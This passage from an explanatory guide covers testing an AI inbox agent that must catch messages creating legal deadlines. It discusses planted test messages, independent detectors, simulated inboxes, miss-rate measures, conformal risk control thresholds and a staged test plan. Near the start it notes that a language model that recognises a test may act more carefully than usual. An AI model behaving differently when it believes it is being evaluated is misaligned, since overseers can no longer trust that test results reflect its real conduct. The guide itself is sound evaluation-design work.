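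Test results can be misleading if the agent or the staff can recognise the planted messages. Clues may include a sender with no order history, unusually tidy prose, or messages that all arrive on weekday mornings. An agent that looks up the order number and finds nothing might reasonably suspect a forgery. A language model that detects a test may also behave more carefully than usual. The company can create real orders for its invented customers, vary the time of arrival and have several people write the messages. It can then ask a separate model to pick out the planted messages from a batch that also contains real ones. If the model does much better than chance, the planted messages are too easy to recognise.

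Planting test messages also changes how reviewers perform. Five planted triggers a month would raise the total from ten to 15, which should keep reviewers more alert. That is useful, but it means the results overstate how well reviewers would do without the tests. Someone must also be on call to reveal each test before a colleague reports a fictional breach to the regulator.

**A second detector** processes the same mail without access to the agent's results. CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel, either once or continuously. People review every message that either system flags. Suppose over a year they confirm 100 triggers that the agent flagged and 80 that the second detector flagged, including 76 that both flagged. The agent caught 76 of the second detector's 80, which suggests a recall of 95%. The estimated total number of triggers is 100 / 0.95, or about 105. The two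 systems found 104 between them, so they seem to have missed about one.

That estimate depends on the two systems making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. Both will catch "my charger caught fire" more easily than a scorch mark mentioned in the last line of a refund request. The counts would be the same if the year had contained 120 triggers and both systems had missed the same 16, but the agent's recall would then be 83%. A detector that works differently, such as a different company's model or a search for product returns with heat damage, makes shared mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

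### Simulated inboxes

In a simulated inbox, software supplies the messages, the other people's replies and a clock that can move forward by hours or days. The test should continue until the company has met the duty, a person has recorded a valid reason why no duty exists, or the due date has passed. If the test ended when the agent flagged the supplier's email, an agent that then forgot about it would still get full marks. PM-Bench simulates a week this way, but its tasks are everyday errands.

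A simulation can include events that a company wouldn't risk in its live inbox. The privacy officer can be on holiday, the scheduler can stop overnight, or software can replace the agent's older messages with a summary that leaves out the deadline.

The results depend on how realistically the test simulates people and events. A scripted privacy officer who always accepts within five minutes makes handover look easy, and a week with an emergency every hour makes the agent unusually watchful. Jumping the clock forward also leaves out the thousands of messages that would normally arrive in between, unless the designers add them.

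The company should run each simulation many times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, as happened in the simulated working days of Barres and colleagues. Even after 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Five measures

Kim and colleagues found that existing guidance on reporting medical AI studies doesn't fully cover escalation to regulators or the work that false alerts create. A company that tests its inbox agent therefore needs its own measures.

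| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by type of trigger | Triggers of one type that the agent flags, divided by all known triggers of that type | The known triggers may be the easy ones |
| Time to recognition | Time from a message's arrival to the opening of its obligation record | Leaving out missed triggers makes the agent look faster |
| Error in the start event | The recorded start minus the correct start, in hours | Early and late errors cancel out in an average |
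| Handovers accepted | Handovers that a named person accepts within a set time, divided by all handovers | People may accept without reading |
| False alarms per reviewer per day | Flagged messages that prove routine, divided by the number of reviewers and working days | The average hides bad days |

Overall recall can hide a high miss rate on one type of message. If an agent catches 285 of 300 test triggers, its recall is 95%, but all 15 misses could be among the test's 20 court orders. Each type therefore needs its own sample. With 60 triggers for each of five types and no misses, the bound on the miss rate for each type is 4.9%. The 1% bound for all 300 together applies only to a mix of triggers like the one in the test.

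When the company measures how long the agent takes to recognize a message that starts a deadline, it should count a missed message as still waiting to be recognized and report the slowest cases as well as the median. It should count start dates the agent sets too late separately from those it sets too early, because only the late ones can cause the company to miss a deadline.

The agent's 200 monthly false alarms come to about 9.5 per working day. At 15 minutes each, they would take one reviewer well over two hours a day, or half that if two reviewers shared them. The company should plant test messages, measure what share the reviewers catch, and compare that with their daily load to find out whether the load is making them careless.

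### Setting a threshold with a bound on misses

An agent that gives each message a score needs a threshold for flagging it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose a threshold that limits the expected share of misses. The method doesn't assume that the scores are real probabilities, so it suits a model whose training weighted misses more heavily.

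The method uses a *calibration set*, here n known triggers that the model hasn't trained on. The company chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of calibration triggers that score below the threshold, and α is the acceptable chance of missing the next trigger. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next trigger as a miss, which is the worst case.

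With 300 triggers and α at 1%, k can be 2, because 3 / 301 is just under 1%. The company then flags every message that scores at least as high as the third lowest of the 300 scores. With fewer than 99 triggers, no value of k satisfies the formula, so the agent has to flag every message.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With any particular set of 300 triggers, the true miss rate has about a 42% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 2.1%. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below 1%, the company has to set the threshold at the lowest of the 300 scores, so that the agent misses none of them. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak model might meet the target only by flagging half the inbox.

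The standard guarantee covers all triggers together, so an agent could still miss court orders much more often than fires. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the method to groups of cases. It is simpler to calibrate each register entry separately, which requires at least 99 triggers per entry for a 1% target, or 19 for a 5% target.

**The bound fails when messages change.** It assumes that the calibration triggers and the next trigger are *exchangeable*, meaning that any of them was equally likely to come last. A new product or reporting law breaks that assumption, and so does a change in how customers write, such as many of them starting to use AI assistants to draft complaints. The assumption may also be false from the start, because known triggers are mostly those that somebody noticed.

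Angelopoulos and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens. For each calibration case, they add to α a distance between 0 and 1, which measures how much that case and the new one differ in their probabilities. With 300 triggers and a distance of 0.01 for each, these distances add up to 3. A miss rate can't exceed 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) show in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* that giving more weight to the most relevant calibration cases can produce a tighter bound, but somebody has to choose the weights well. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that can hold when the data change, provided the user already knows how the old and new data differ. A company seldom knows in advance how next month's mail will differ from past mail.

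New kinds of case are the hardest. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies the method to screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tests it by holding back whole biological families. The distances between the held-back families and the rest ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, and these distances affected the bound more than the size of the calibration set did. The equivalent for an inbox would be to calibrate without any court orders and then test on them. If the result were poor, the company would have reason not to rely on the bound when it adds a new duty to the register.

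### A test plan for the five messages

The charger company could test its agent as follows before it lets the agent close tickets. The sample sizes and pass marks are illustrative.

1. **Fix the system.** The company records the model version, settings, instructions, trigger register and thresholds, and writes down the pass marks. Kim and colleagues found that studies often reported model versions, prompts and variation between runs inconsistently, which makes it hard to know what a result applies to.
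2. **Run an enriched test set.** It contains 60 triggers of each of the five types and 3,000 randomly chosen routine messages. Two people label each message without knowing the agent's answer. To pass, the agent must catch every trigger and flag no more than 2% of the routine messages. If it misses one, the company fixes the cause and repeats the test with 60 new triggers of that type, because the old ones have become training material.
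3. **Test matched pairs.** The agent gets 20 pairs for each type and must get both messages right in at least 19.
4. **Simulate a month.** The company runs the five messages 20 times among 10,000 routine ones, from Friday 4 December 2026 to Tuesday 5 January 2027. The privacy officer is away in some runs. In others, the supplier writes on Saturday about an earlier phone call, which moves the breach deadline to 16:00 that day. Any missed duty is a failure.
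5. **Run a pilot for a month.** The agent reads live mail but can't reply or close tickets, and staff work as usual. People review everything that the agent or a second detector flags, plus 500 other messages, drawn mainly from refund requests and replies to closed tickets.
6. **Plant messages after launch.** Each month the company plants one trigger of each type, at random times that include nights and weekends. After a year without a miss, the upper bound for the five types together is 4.9%.
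7. **Repeat the tests after changes.** A new model has to pass the whole test set again. A new register entry needs its own triggers and matched pairs, and the company recalibrates any threshold that it set by conformal risk control.

In the simulation, the agent has to do more than flag each message:

| Message | Result required in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Burned table | The product safety manager receives all four heat complaints and decides by Monday which reporting date applies |
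| Supplier's "unusual access" | By 11:00 on Monday, or the earlier time if the facts change, the privacy officer notifies the authority or records why no notice is due |
| "what do you have on me?" | The former customer receives a full answer by 4 January |
| Court order | A lawyer accepts it on Friday, checks that it is genuine and confirms the due date, and the company complies on time |
| Price notice | A named person decides whether to object, and any objection reaches the vendor by 31 December |

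A smaller company could use 30 triggers of each type instead of 60, but the upper bound on the miss rate for each type would then be 9.5% even with a perfect score. It should cut triggers about price notices before those about fires. Whatever the sample size, the company should decide before launch what happens after a miss. For example, if the agent overlooks a planted message about a fire or an injury, the company could, that same day, revoke its authority to close refund tickets, and restore it only after the agent passes a test on new messages.
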